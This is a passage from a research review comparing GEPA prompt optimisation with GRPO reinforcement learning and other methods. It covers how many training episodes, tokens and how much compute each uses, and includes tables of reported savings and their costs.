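| LiveBench, mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer episodes than GRPO. This figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 episodes, but GRPO's final score on that task was lower than the original prompt's. Counting its full budget on each task, GEPA used about a sixth as many episodes as GRPO on average. It used most of its episodes to compare candidate prompts on the validation set, and only 79 to 737 per task to get feedback for new prompts.

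GRPO's weak results make the comparison harder to interpret. On HotpotQA, 24,000 episodes improved accuracy by only 1 point, which may mean that the settings were poor or the run was too short. GRPO did much better on AIME, where the model lacks a skill that a prompt can't easily supply.

Independent evidence is limited. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) applied GEPA to a DeepSeek model on MATH-500 problems. Validation accuracy rose from 85.9% to 91.9% in two rounds, and the improvement on held-out problems was statistically significant. Part of the gain came from format rules, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which made nearly correct answers match the answer key. The study tested the prompt from only one optimization run, so it can't show how much results would vary between runs.

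*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against treating such comparisons as tests of whether prompting or reinforcement learning is better in general, because the methods differ in the behavior they can produce, how efficiently they search and how much information their feedback contains. The paper cites work by Chang and Chen in which a simpler method of rewriting prompts was competitive with GRPO on some tasks and worse on others.

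### Savings and costs

The reported savings use different units and baselines, so they don't show which method is best.

| Method | Reported saving | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step rewards from continuations | 1.5 points higher accuracy after equal updates | About 11 times as many tokens per update |
| Choosing prompts by predicted pass rate | 22% fewer tokens for the same accuracy | Scoring extra prompts; 9% to 14% more training time for the same number of tokens |
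| On-policy distillation | 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning | A teacher that already has the skill |
| Self-distillation from feedback | A quarter as many answers on programming | Informative feedback and a model that can use it |
| Rewriting prompts | About a sixth as many episodes on average | Written feedback, a model to revise the prompt, and a longer prompt at every use |

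Distillation and written feedback save the most episodes because they add information that a single score leaves out. Continuations also add information, but this requires running more attempts and checking whether each one succeeds. In effect, they replace scored episodes with text that looks unscored but takes as much compute to generate. Prompt selection adds no feedback but avoids attempts from which the policy would learn little.

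Using fewer episodes may matter more than using fewer tokens when each attempt is slow or expensive, for example because an agent has to run a long experiment or pay for an outside service. GEPA's extra model calls would then add little to the total time or expense. Sampled continuations would still add a lot, because each one would have to repeat the rest of the task.

None of these experiments measured whether finer feedback reduces the number of human preference labels needed. They relied on answer keys, program tests, automatic feedback or another model. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA can use written explanations from human graders, so a labeler who explains why one answer is better could give it more information than the choice alone. Writing an explanation takes longer than making a choice, so a fair test would have to compare the two at equal labeling time.
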